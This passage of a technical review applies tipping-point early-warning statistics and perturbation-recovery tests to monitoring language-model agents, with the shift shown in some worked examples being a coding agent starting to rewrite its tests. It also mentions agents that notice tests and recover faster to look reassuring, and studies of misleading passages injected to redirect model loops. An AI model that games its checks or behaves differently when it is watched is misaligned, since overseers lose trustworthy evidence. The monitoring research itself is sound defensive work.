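Most of TipPFN's advantage comes from the examples. Without them, it did worse than the plain trend in variance on the harvesting and slow-driver data, and no method did much better than guessing on seizures. The comparison also favours TipPFN in the simulations, as Sevinchan and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the extra variables it was given responded directly to the driver. TipPFN also did worse when the examples came from a different version of the same system, so examples from one agent or task may not work well for another.

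### Koopman residuals

A Koopman operator describes a system through chosen functions of its state, such as x and x², and predicts their average next values with a linear rule. *Generalized Stochastic Resilience for Early Warning Signals Based on Koopman Operator* (2025) proposed using this rule's error, called the residual, as a warning. Near a bifurcation, a rule with a limited number of terms fits less well, and random disturbances add more to the error.

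In the AR(1) process, whether the prediction error rises as the process slows depends on which functions the rule predicts. If the rule predicts only x, its average squared error is s², the variance of the noise at each step, which does not change as φ rises. If the rule also predicts x², the additional error is 2s⁴ + 4φ²s²V, where V is the variance of x. With s = 1, this additional error grows from 3.3 at φ = 0.5 to 19 at φ = 0.9.

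*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) added the driver to the functions, so that the residual also grows when a system falls behind a fast-moving stable state. In six simulated systems, three approaching a bifurcation and three with a driver that could move too fast, the Koopman indicators generally had higher AUCs than variance and autocorrelation. The difference was most useful with fast drivers, where variance and autocorrelation often rose whether or not the system went on to tip.

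They also applied the method to ten runs of a full climate model. The Atlantic circulation weakened severely in two of the runs, and the residual separated those two from the rest more clearly than variance or autocorrelation did. But two runs is a small sample, and measures of recovery disagreed. One suggested that disturbances died away more slowly in the two weakening runs, while another gave longer recovery times for the other eight.

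The operator has to know which driver to include, and some choices worked much better than others in the climate model. Nathaniel and colleagues also found that when the driver changed quickly, the rise was hard to interpret without comparison runs that did not tip. The real Atlantic can't be rerun, but a developer can run copies of an agent, change their circumstances at different speeds, and measure how large the residual becomes in the copies that keep their usual behaviour.

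## Telling slower recovery from changing inputs, noise and weights

Variance and autocorrelation can both rise clearly even when an agent recovers as quickly as before. The cause may be a change in the disturbances, in the kind of work the agent gets, or in how the operator measures its behaviour.

### What else moves the indicators

The first row of the table is an AR(1) process with φ = 0.5, so half of each deviation carries over to the next step. Each later row changes one thing.

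| What changes | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 times | 0.50 |
| Recovery slows (φ rises to 0.8) | 2.1 times | 0.80 |
| The variance of the disturbances doubles | 2.0 times | 0.50 |
| Successive disturbances of the same size become correlated at 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0.80 |
| Measurement error grows from nothing to the size of the fluctuations | 2.0 times | 0.25 |

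Stronger disturbances raise only the variance. Measurement error raises the variance but lowers the autocorrelation, because the errors at successive steps are independent. Using a second language model to score an agent's replies adds such errors, which grow if the scorer becomes less consistent. Imperfect medical tests cause the same problem in epidemiology, limiting how well the indicators can identify an emerging epidemic, according to *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025).

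Correlated disturbances, or red noise, are the hardest to tell from slower recovery. An agent meets them whenever trouble comes in streaks, such as a server outage that causes an hour of error messages. If ρ is the correlation between successive disturbances, the autocorrelation of the record is

(φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ)

Swapping φ and ρ changes neither this value nor the correlations over longer gaps. An agent that recovers slowly from brief disturbances can therefore produce a record with the same statistics as one that recovers quickly from lasting disturbances.

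Some studies have suggested that rising autocorrelation alone may be enough for a warning, as Wagner and Eisenman (2016) note in *False alarms*, which examines how the indicators falsely predict an abrupt loss of sea ice. Requiring both autocorrelation and variance to rise is safer because it rules out stronger disturbances and measurement error as the only cause, but it does not rule out noise that is getting redder. Noise that is equally red throughout is less of a problem because it raises the level of the indicators without creating a trend. Masuda still detected most approaching bifurcations under such noise using only the variance.

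### Averages that overlap

Language agents have a further source of false slowing. Suppose an operator's dashboard shows the average length of all the replies an agent sent in the past hour, and updates after each reply. The replies are independent of one another and have variance s². If k replies fall within the hour, each average shares k − 1 of them with the average before it. The variance of the average is s²/k and the covariance of two successive averages is (k − 1)s²/k², so the autocorrelation is

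(k − 1)/k

If the agent gets faster and k grows from 2 to 20, the autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Nothing has slowed, because no reply affects the next. The variance falls tenfold, from s²/2 to s²/20, which should make the operator doubt that the higher autocorrelation reflects slower recovery.

But if the dashboard shows a total instead of an average, such as the amount refunded in the past hour, the variance is ks² and rises tenfold as the autocorrelation rises. In a real AR(1) process, the same rise in autocorrelation would come with an eightfold rise in variance, so the two cases look very similar.

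Correlations over longer gaps can distinguish slower recovery from the effect of overlapping windows. With overlapping windows, the correlation falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a gap of k replies, the length of the window. In an AR(1) process with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, the correlation would still be 0.36 at a gap of 20 replies. The simplest solution is to record each reply separately. The same problem arises with any summary of a context that keeps getting longer.

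### Changing work, context and weights

The indicators rely on a record being stationary within each window, meaning its average, variance and correlations stay the same. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, describes window length as a compromise, because a shorter window comes closer to stationarity but contains fewer measurements. Lehnertz also advises keeping all recording and analysis settings constant, since changing them can itself produce a trend. For an agent, those settings include the embedding model and any program that scores replies.

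A change in the mix of tasks can raise both the variance and the autocorrelation. Suppose a coding agent runs its tests 4 times on an average bug fix and 10 times on an average new feature, with a variance of 4 in both cases. The tasks come in batches, so the types of successive tasks have a correlation of 0.8. When new features make up 5% of the work, the number of test runs per task has a variance of 5.7 and an autocorrelation of 0.24. When they make up half, these rise to 13 and 0.55, even though the agent handles each type of task exactly as before. Subtracting the average for each type removes the effect, provided the operator knows the types.

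A growing context can slow recovery without any bifurcation ahead. In a model that gives every message in its context equal weight, a misleading message that arrives 20th has a weight of 1/20, which halves after 20 more messages. One that arrives 200th has a weight of 1/200, which takes 200 more messages to halve. As the context grows, the agent's behaviour would fluctuate less, and each fluctuation would last longer. Real models do not weight messages equally, so it's unclear how large the effect is in practice.

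In an agent that keeps learning, changing the learning rate, which sets how far each round of training moves the model, has a similar effect. Suppose each night's training moves the shop's customer-service agent a fifth of the way towards the refund share that the day's ratings favour. The autocorrelation from night to night is then 0.8. If the developer halves the learning rate, so that the agent moves only a tenth of the way, the autocorrelation rises to 0.9 and the variance falls by about half. Developers often lower the learning rate as training goes on, so an operator should check the training schedule before suspecting a loss of stability.

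### How fast the driver moves

A fast driver also makes the record non-stationary, and its effect on the signal depends on how much of the record the operator analyses. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, simulated populations under harvesting that increased at ten different speeds, with 100 runs at each. When they analysed only the last 240 measurements before each collapse, faster drivers gave stronger trends because they covered more of the distance to the bifurcation in that time. When they used the whole record, slower drivers generally gave stronger trends because their records were longer.

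An operator whose system deletes logs after a fixed number of actions could miss a slow approach to a behaviour change, because the indicators would be high throughout the surviving log but would hardly rise. Keeping a summary of the agent's early behaviour avoids this and takes little storage.

A driver that changes faster also leaves less time to act. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested this with a metre-long air duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. When the mesh is heated slowly, the air begins to oscillate loudly at a power of about 600 watts. Pavithran and Sujith raised the voltage at various speeds and measured the pressure 10,000 times a second. Autocorrelation gave a warning well before the oscillations began, but variance rose only at about the time they started. The warning time was shorter when the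 voltage rose faster, and they concluded that at very high speeds it might be too short to act on.

The oscillations also began late, in one fast run about 470 watts past the threshold. This delay can make an alarm look early when it sounds before the oscillations but after the bifurcation. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) shows that for a saddle-node, at realistic driver speeds, slowing may become detectable only long after the point of no return. Stopping the driver then would no longer keep the system in its regime. The operator would have to reverse the driver, for example by clearing the agent's context instead of just pausing the job.

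### Disturbances that grow before they fade

In some systems, a small disturbance causes a large swing before it dies away. Mathematicians call these systems non-normal. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, reduce them to two variables:

dn/dt = −αn + r/κ + noise

dr/dt = κn − αr + noise

For a coding agent, n could stand for confusion in its plan and r for faulty edits. When κ is large, a little confusion produces many faulty edits, but faulty edits hardly affect the plan. The system's two recovery rates, α − 1 and α + 1, don't depend on κ. With α = 1.5, a disturbance of size 1 in n pushes r up to 0.27 when κ is 1 and up to 27 when κ is 100, and r then fades at the same rates in both cases. The variance of r grows roughly as the square of κ.

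If κ rises over time, perhaps because a developer lets the agent edit more files at once, the record of faulty edits looks like that of an agent approaching a bifurcation. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, simulated a rising κ and compared it with real slowing. In one record, κ rose from 1 to 100 while the slower recovery rate stayed at 0.5, and in the other, κ stayed at 1 while that rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01.

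| | κ rises | Recovery slows |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in variance | 980 times | 8.7 times |
| Autocorrelation | 0.991 to 0.9997 | 0.983 to 0.9981 |
| Estimated recovery rate | 0.480 to 0.487 | 0.497 to 0.048 |
| Non-normality index | 1.1 to 230 | about 0.5 throughout |

Both standard indicators gave the stronger warning in the record where stability never changed. The last two rows show how to distinguish the two cases. Chekroun and Lucarini estimated the recovery rate by fitting a model to both variables at once, which separates amplification from recovery. Their index is 2λV/σ², where λ is the slowest recovery rate, V the variance and σ the strength of the noise. It equals one when a single variable follows V = σ²/(2λ). They prove that it cannot exceed one in any system whose fluctuations would look statistically the same if the record ran backwards. A value above one therefore shows that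 something other than slow recovery is adding to the variance.

The test needs a lot of data. Each window covered about 1,000 recovery times, which would be 10,000 actions for a coding agent that recovers in ten actions. An operator can also estimate the index from one variable, but the estimates vary more. Measuring too rarely biases the estimate downwards, so a low value does not rule out amplification.

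Troude and colleagues argue that amplification of this kind is probably much more common than real bifurcations, since most systems are non-normal to some degree. They also report signs of it in brain recordings from an epileptic seizure. But a system can be strongly non-normal without setting off a detector that looks for a trend. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which describes a platform for AI research agents, reports a study the platform ran on simulated systems with ten variables. A standard detector raised false alarms in about 3% of runs when non-normality was strong but steady, and in 94% to 100% when it grew.

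The study also concluded that more data makes the detector worse. This makes sense because the variance in these systems does rise, and a longer record reduces the chance variation that might have hidden the rise, making a false alarm more likely. The study did not settle whether the same mechanism operates in a nonlinear model of interacting species, where many of the results overlapped and the direction of the effect reversed.

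Such an alarm may still be useful. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) show in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* that fluctuations in epidemic models can grow in the same way, and they propose using this growth to anticipate waves of infection where there is no bifurcation. A burst of faulty edits could likewise do damage, even if the agent then returns to its usual work.

### Estimating the recovery rate directly

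Changes in the noise matter less if the operator estimates the recovery rate directly. In *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) group the measurements by value and average the change that follows each value. This average shows how strongly the system pulls back from that value, and its slope near the stable state gives λ. The average squared change gives the strength of the noise.

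They tested the method on a simulated system that approached a saddle-node while σ fell from 0.2 to 0.06. Slower recovery raises the variance, but σ² fell by a factor of 11, so the variance fell overall while the autocorrelation rose. An operator might have dismissed this pattern, because overlapping averages, a longer context and a lower learning rate also produce it, but the method's estimate of λ correctly fell.

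Noise can also depend on the state of the system. In a plankton model that Morr and colleagues used, the noise was proportional to the number of prey. As the prey declined towards a collapse, the noise weakened and the variance of their numbers fell. The method attributed the fall in variance to the weaker noise and still detected the loss of stability.

This approach assumes white noise and frequent measurements. Morr and colleagues tested whether each indicator could distinguish a recovery rate of 1 from a rate of 0.1. With short or widely spaced records, ordinary variance and autocorrelation did better than the new estimate. The new estimate did as well once a window covered about 100 of the shorter recovery times, with ten measurements in each. For the coding agent that recovers in ten actions, this means measuring each of 1,000 actions to detect a tenfold fall in its recovery rate.

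For red noise, Morr and colleagues refer to separate work by Boettner and Boers and by Morr and Boers. Because φ and ρ are interchangeable in the simple model above, a method that uses only the trace needs an extra assumption to tell them apart, such as that the disturbances fade faster than the system recovers. An agent's operator may not need this assumption, because error messages and user requests are in the log and the operator can measure their correlation separately.

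### Comparing copies at one moment

When the driver changes quickly, any rolling window mixes measurements from different conditions. Clarke and colleagues avoided windows by calculating the variance across ten places in a simulated landscape at a single moment. They calculated autocorrelation similarly, by comparing each place's deviation from the average with its deviation a moment later.

In their model, rolling windows were of some use only if the approach to the bifurcation lasted at least about 13 times the initial recovery time, or over 130 times if the window length was poorly chosen. The comparison across places still did better than guessing when the approach lasted barely longer than one recovery time. It also raised fewer false alarms when the driver was moving away from the bifurcation.

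An operator could do the same with 100 copies of a coding agent at the same step of similar jobs. The variance across 100 independent copies has a standard error of about 14%, so a doubling would be easy to see. However, the copies must not influence one another much, because the method failed in Clarke's model once disturbances spread over a distance comparable to the whole landscape. Agents that read each other's messages would have the same problem.

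As with pooled records, the copies must also have the same usual behaviour. Stronger disturbances raise the variance across copies just as they raise it over time, so this method deals with a fast driver but not with changing noise.

### Repeated tests and frozen copies

A direct way to rule out changes in the work is to test the agent repeatedly on the same inputs. The shop could give a copy of its customer-service agent the same 50 disputes every night after training, and keep the results out of the training data. If the agent's answers start to vary more from night to night, changes in customers' disputes cannot be the direct cause.

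With 50 disputes and an average refund share of 10%, chance gives each night's share a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The test also covers only the situations in the set, and an agent that can tell the test from real work may behave differently on it. If the agent's weights stay fixed, the copy must include its current context and memory. Otherwise every test starts from the same state, and the results cannot change.

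A frozen copy of the agent serves as a control on real inputs. The shop could save the agent as it was a month ago and have this copy decide the same disputes as the live agent, without sending its decisions to customers. If the disputes become more varied, the variance should rise in both. Suppose the variance of the disturbances doubles while φ in the live agent rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The frozen copy's variance then doubles, and the live agent's rises about fourfold. Dividing the live agent's variance by the copy's gives 2.1, the rise that slower recovery alone would cause. Clarke and colleagues used a simulated version of this control, in which they kept the driver fixed and counted how often the indicators rose anyway.

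The control works best when the inputs do not depend on what the agent does. A coding agent's next error message depends on its last edit, so a frozen copy that received the live agent's messages would be reading about edits it had never made. The copy could work on its own program instead, but then the two would no longer receive the same inputs. If the agent's weights never change, freezing them makes no difference, and the operator would have to restore an early version of the context before each comparison.

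A frozen copy can show that a change began inside the live agent, but not whether slower recovery, a lower learning rate or growing amplification caused it. It can also make a real approach to a shift look harmless. At the shop, customers who hear that the agent is generous ask for more refunds, which helps push the agent into a new regime. The frozen copy receives those extra requests too, so its record changes along with the live agent's. An operator who concluded that only the inputs had changed would miss part of the feedback that drives the shift.

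## Disturbing the agent and timing its recovery

An operator who can copy an agent can measure its recovery directly. One copy receives a small, known disturbance, such as a misleading error message, and another carries on without it. Fitting a curve to the difference between them over time gives the recovery rate λ, the rate at which the effect dies away. *Network Critical Slowing Down* (2022) treats measuring recovery as the deterministic way to detect a bifurcation, and measuring variance and autocorrelation as the stochastic way. Researchers timed recovery from disturbances in the finger-movement experiments. Biologists have done the same with cyanobacteria, which recovered more slowly from small disturbances as the light approached a critical level.

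### Why a known disturbance needs fewer assumptions

Suppose both copies follow the AR(1) process, so a fraction φ of each deviation survives to the next step. Subtracting one record from the other gives a difference d that follows the same rule:

d(t+1) = φd(t) + noise

The noise averages zero, so across many pairs of copies the average difference is

d(t) = φ^t d(0) = d(0)e^(−λt)

with time counted in steps. Neither the strength of the noise nor its correlation over time appears in this formula. A noisier agent needs more pairs, but the noise does not bias the result. Red noise also stops being a problem. In an ordinary record, φ and the correlation of the disturbances, ρ, are interchangeable, but a known push fades at a rate that depends only on φ. Changes in the agent's work cancel out as long as both copies get the same tasks.

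The test can also distinguish slow recovery from disturbances that grow before they fade. If a little confusion leads to many faulty edits, the difference between the copies rises and then falls at the usual rate, so the operator can estimate λ from the falling part.

The push must still move the agent in the direction in which recovery is slowing, and the recorded variable must reflect movement in that direction. But the operator can choose the push, whereas in the predator model of Boerlijst and colleagues, whether a warning appeared depended on which random disturbances occurred.

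*Network resilience* (2020) notes that a test disturbance can be small enough to carry no risk of tipping the system, but that systematic testing is impractical in most natural systems. Researchers can't copy a lake or repeat its weather, for example. But an agent's developer can save the agent's context, memory and files, plus its weights if it is still learning, then start hundreds of copies from that state and delete any that a disturbance ruins.

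*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) shows how precise such a disturbance can be. It compares runs of an agent that start from the same task state in the same environment and differ only in whether the agent sees current information, outdated information or none. However, the surrounding software triggers "recovery" in this study after a set number of actions, for example by fetching the current information. The comparison therefore shows whether this help works, but not how fast the agent returns to its usual behaviour without it.

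### How large a push moves a language model

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much text it takes to knock a language model out of a settled pattern. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, reading its own earlier output at each step. Only the latest 12,000 characters stayed in its context. At step 15, the disturbed runs received an extra passage from a late step of a different run, so it resembled something the model might have written.

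To track each run, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of the context into an embedding and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. Each disturbed run had two undisturbed runs for comparison. Pairs of undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 35% of the time because the model picks its words partly at random. The table shows the results for 200 disturbed runs at each dose.

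| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Excess over the 35% due to chance | Jumped at once and ended in the same new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 7 points | 4% |
| 50 | 51% | 16 points | 7% |
| 120 | 63% | 28 points | 9% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 points | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 points | 16% |

The study's main estimate is that about 40 tokens, or two sentences, change the final cluster in half of the runs, but most of those runs would have differed from their comparison run anyway. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the starting texts came from only five families.

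Many of the runs that changed cluster after the push did not stay in the new one. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the original one and 24 were in some other cluster. So 56 runs, or 28% of the 200, changed cluster immediately and ended outside their original cluster. Kaplanski gives this share as about 36%, which does not fit the counts, since only 34.5% of the runs changed cluster immediately.

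Some of the 12 clusters are also probably parts of the same basin, because a method that looks for dense regions found only two in undisturbed runs of this kind. How often two runs end in different clusters by chance seems to depend on how the clusters are drawn. In a smaller experiment, inserting random words changed the final cluster in only 18% of runs, while 35% of undisturbed pairs in the main experiment ended in different clusters. Each experiment therefore needs its own undisturbed pairs for comparison.

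### How the rule for keeping context changed the results

In the main experiment, the inserted passage dropped out of the model's context after 10 to 15 steps. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history kept. With a 400-token passage, 53% of runs jumped and ended outside their original cluster, and with 1,500 tokens 79% did. The share of runs that ended in the cluster they had first jumped to was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. After another 50 steps, these shares were 53%, 46% and 46%, so most of the dip at 2,000 tokens came from stopping the runs too early.

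Kaplanski concludes that a loop is harder to redirect permanently if the disturbance drops out of its context. That is plausible, but the comparison at 400 tokens is weak evidence for it. When the passage was inserted, it and the text so far still fitted within the 12,000-character limit, so both kinds of loop should have jumped equally often. But 68% of the full-history runs jumped, about twice the share in the main experiment, most likely because the clusters differed between the two experiments. In both experiments, about four in five of the runs that jumped ended outside their original cluster. The loop with limited context received no more than 400 tokens, so the stronger effects at higher doses may come as much from the longer passages as from the longer memory.

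In a better comparison, Kaplanski varied only how long a 200-token passage stayed in the model's context, either leaving it there or removing it after one step. The run ended in a different cluster from its comparison run in 70% of cases when the passage stayed and in 36% when it was removed.

The gap was larger in a loop where the model repeatedly paraphrased its own text and kept only the latest version. Replacing that version with the passage changed the final cluster in 98% of runs, while showing the passage for one step changed it in 18%. The replacement erased everything the model had to return to, so the 98% does not mean that the model's tendency to return to its pattern was weak. If an agent regularly replaces its history with a summary, a misleading message that gets into the summary could redirect the agent in the same way.

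### The size of the push and the speed of return

Kaplanski measured how large a push is needed to move a run. This corresponds to the distance from the valley bottom to the hilltop, not to the recovery rate. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, the distance and the recovery rate shrink together, and both equal 2√p in the units used earlier.

If an operator repeated the dose experiment as the driver advanced, the required dose should therefore fall towards zero. It should also fall when a valley narrows without becoming shallower, a danger that measuring recovery times would not reveal.

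Kaplanski did not move a driver towards a known shift, but came closest by comparing passages inserted at steps 5, 15 and 25, when the context had grown to different lengths. In the text-continuation loop, the share of runs that ended in a different cluster hardly changed, at 60%, 54% and 62%. In conversations between a curious user and a helpful agent, it was 72%, 78% and 52%. The lower figure at step 25 could mean that the conversations had settled more firmly, but these runs also had only a few steps left to diverge.

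The study includes plots of how far runs moved from their earlier position and whether they came back. In the text-continuation loop, the effect of an inserted passage built up gradually. Kaplanski fitted no recovery rates to these curves, so they do not show whether recovery slows before a change.

### Other ways to score recovery

Some effects of a disturbance appear late, and an operator who stops measuring after one turn will miss them. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compares clean and disturbed runs of scientific agents. It calls an effect local if it stays within one turn, recovered if it spreads to later turns and then disappears, and persistent if it is still there at the end. For two kinds of disturbance, 74% and 58% of failures appeared only after at least two more turns, when the agent used the affected information.

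The inputs that follow a disturbance also affect when the agent recovers. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gave an agent a numerical mood, updated it after each turn and included it in the next prompt. In a scripted conversation of 25 turns, the other speaker became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The agent counted as recovered at the first turn after its mood's lowest point when the mood was positive. In two versions of the system, the agent recovered at turn 14 in all five runs, the same turn the other speaker became conciliatory, and Subaharan attributes the timing to this outside input. To measure an agent's own recovery, researchers must end the disturbance and then give the agent the same inputs as the undisturbed copy.

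Another drawback of waiting for a score to cross a fixed line is that the result depends on the size of the push. If the recovery time is ten actions, doubling the push delays the crossing by seven actions even though the agent recovers at the same rate.

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose a score that adjusts for this, though they do not test it. They measure how far an agent's active instructions have drifted from the intended ones, apply K corrective steps and calculate

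R = 1 − (remaining distance)/(initial distance)

with negative values set to zero. If the K steps contain no corrections and the distance shrinks by the same fraction each time, 1 − R equals φ^K. A score of 0.6 after five steps would then mean φ = 0.83. An operator should average the distances over many runs before computing R, because setting negative values to zero in each run makes recovery look better than it is. Perrier and Bennett also point out that an agent can restate its rules correctly when asked without having all of them in its context when it acts. It is therefore safer to measure recovery from what the agent does than from what it says about itself.

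Some agents do not recover along a smooth curve. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that EvoCUA-32B, a model that operates a computer, corrected its mistakes so rarely that more attempts tended to take it further off course. For such an agent, the share of copies that never recover is more informative than an average recovery rate.

### A protocol

For the coding agent that may start rewriting its tests, the suspected driver is the number of failed attempts in its context. A test could work as follows.

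1. Save the agent's complete state after 10, 20, 30 and 40 failed attempts, using several different jobs so that the result does not depend on one of them.
2. From each saved state, start pairs of copies in an environment where they cannot affect real users or systems. Give both copies the same task, and show one of them a misleading error message.
3. Choose a message whose effect stays within the basin. Weakening it by half should halve the difference between the copies at every step without changing how fast the difference fades. If some copies never return, the message is too strong.
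4. After each action, record the probability that the model assigns to departing from its usual editing and testing. Continue for one or two recovery times.
5. Average the differences over all pairs and fit a recovery rate at each number of failed attempts.
6. Repeat the test with harmless text of the same length in place of the failed attempts.

The last step is needed because a longer context can slow recovery without any loss of stability. If recovery slows just as much with harmless text, the failures are not the cause.

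The operator should also look at individual copies of the agent. If a tenth of them never return to their earlier behaviour and the rest return quickly, the average looks like a single slow, incomplete recovery.

### A worked fit

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the average difference, in percentage points, between disturbed and undisturbed copies of the agent, starting from the first action after the error message.

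| Failed attempts | 0 actions | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions | 8 actions | λ per action | Recovery time, in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0.196 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.178 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.136 | 7.3 |
| 40 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 0.096 | 10.4 |

Taking natural logarithms turns the exponential curve into a straight line:

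ln d(t) = ln d(0) − λt

In the first row, the logarithms are 3.00, 2.64, 2.08, 1.95 and 1.39. To find the slope of the best-fitting line, we subtract the average time, 4, from each time, multiply each difference by the logarithm at that time, add the products and divide by the sum of the squared differences. This gives −7.82/40, or −0.196, so λ is 0.196.

The recovery time doubles between 10 and 40 failed attempts. Wissel's method locates a threshold without crossing it by fitting a straight line to the squares of λ, which here are 0.038, 0.032, 0.019 and 0.009. The line reaches zero at about 49 failed attempts.

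Suppose there are 200 pairs at each number of failed attempts, and the recorded probability varies between copies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each entry in the table then has a standard error of 1 point. The standard error of λ is about 0.03 in the first row and 0.01 in the last, so the fall from 0.196 to 0.096 is about three standard errors. The estimate of the threshold is much less certain and could easily be off by ten failed attempts. Using a straight line also assumes that a saddle-node is approaching, which the operator cannot know in advance.

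If the operator can record only whether each copy departs from its routine, the test needs 10 to 15 times as many pairs. Some late differences will then be zero or negative and have no logarithm. Leaving them out would make recovery look slower than it is, so the operator should fit the exponential curve directly to the averages.

With 200 pairs of copies and nine recorded actions per copy, the test takes 3,600 actions per row, or 14,400 in total. By comparison, about 2,000 actions from an ordinary record were enough to detect a near doubling of the recovery time. But the copies can all run at once, so each row takes only as long as nine actions, and the driver hardly changes in that time.

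### Disturbances that stay and tests that the agent notices

An error message usually stays in the agent's context, so its influence may never end. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examined questions that language models stopped answering correctly during a conversation. The correct answer sometimes came back only in a fresh context, and sometimes only after some neutral exchanges. When a fresh context was needed, something in the old one was keeping the model in its new state, and waiting would not have brought the answer back.

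An operator can allow for a lasting effect by fitting d(t) = c + ae^(−λt), where c is the part of the difference that remains and a is the part that fades. The operator can also run a second set of copies in which the message disappears after one step, as in the loop experiments. Any difference that persists in those copies comes from the agent's own reaction to the message. Leaving the message in place is closer to real use, so an operator would need both versions.

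An agent may also notice that it is being tested. If it expects someone to check its work, it might return to its usual routine faster than it would on a real job, making the recovery rate misleadingly reassuring. Error messages copied from real logs are harder to recognise as part of a test than invented ones. The operator can also compare the agent's recovery time in the test with its recovery times after similar errors in live use.

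Tests on copies also leave out any part of the system that the operator cannot copy, such as its customers' responses. The shop could give one copy of its customer-service agent a night of unusual ratings and then retrain both copies on the same stored disputes. But stored disputes do not include the extra requests that a generous agent attracts, so the copies could keep recovering quickly even when the live agent and its customers together were close to a shift.

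## Setting an alarm and counting false ones

Computing an indicator, or timing the recovery of disturbed copies, gives an operator a number, but someone still has to decide how high that number must go before anyone acts. In *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions*, Diekert, Heyen and colleagues (2025) describe an early warning system as an indicator combined with a trigger value. The decision-maker learns only whether the indicator exceeds the trigger value.

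### Missed shifts against false alarms

A low trigger value catches more of the coming shifts but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for one indicator across all trigger values. Each trigger value gives one point on the curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate, the share of coming shifts that set off the alarm, on the vertical axis. An indicator that contains no information gives a diagonal line, because its alarm goes off equally often whether or not a shift is coming. A good indicator gives a curve that rises steeply near the left edge. The AUC used earlier to compare classifiers is the area under the ROC curve.

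The table shows some points on the curve for the earlier example of an agent whose autocorrelation rises from 0.5 in one window to 0.7 in a later one.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate, 50 measurements per window | Detection rate, 200 measurements per window |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 89% |
| 5% | 35% | 81% |
| 1% | 14% | 58% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 45% |

The AUC is 0.81 with 50 measurements and 0.96 with 200. Even with 200 measurements, the alarm misses more than half of the shifts if the operator can accept false alarms in only 0.4% of cases.

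In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings calculated such curves for three records: a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, water fleas that experimenters pushed towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted their two models, one stable and one approaching a saddle-node, to each record and simulated 500 new records from each model. The table compares the trend in variance with their likelihood method, which measures how much better the second model fits.

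| Record | Measurements | False alarms at 90% detection, variance | False alarms at 90% detection, likelihood | Detection at 5% false alarms, variance | Detection at 5% false alarms, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

Sounding the alarm at random in 90% of cases would detect 90% of the shifts, with a 90% false alarm rate. On the ice core, variance did no better. For the simulated population, variance gave slightly fewer false alarms than the likelihood method when both detected 90% of the shifts, but it detected less than half as many shifts when both had a 5% false alarm rate. The better indicator can therefore depend on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

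The test conditions were favourable because every simulated shift was a saddle-node with a steadily moving driver. The likelihood method had a further advantage because the simulated records came from the same two models it compares. Its perfect score on the ice core shows that those two models are easy to tell apart with 121 measurements. The method could still give a wrong result for a real climate that fits neither model.

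Boettiger and Hastings also object to the common practice of fixing the false alarm rate at 5% and accepting whatever detection rate results. This treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, raising the trigger from one standard deviation to two cut false alarms from over 50% to about 10%, while still detecting up to 65% of collapses. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

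### Records chosen because they collapsed

Suppose a suspect's blood matches a sample from a crime scene, and only one person in 1,000 would match by chance. In a city of a million people, about 1,000 would match, nearly all of them innocent. A prosecutor who argues that the suspect has only a one in 1,000 chance of being innocent has confused the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

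In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings argue that researchers studying early warnings are prone to a similar mistake. They often cannot experiment on a lake or a climate, so they look for past records that ended in a sudden shift. If variance and autocorrelation rise before the shift, they count the record as evidence for the method. But when Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in constant conditions and kept only those that happened to collapse, they found rising variance and autocorrelation in these too. A population that collapses by chance has usually taken many steps in the same direction, which raises its autocorrelation, and has moved unusually far from its average, which raises its variance.

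The ecologist John Drake suggested that this bias might help to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings disagreed in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*. They showed that the same pattern also comes before large excursions that end harmlessly, so an alarm based on it would sound before those too.

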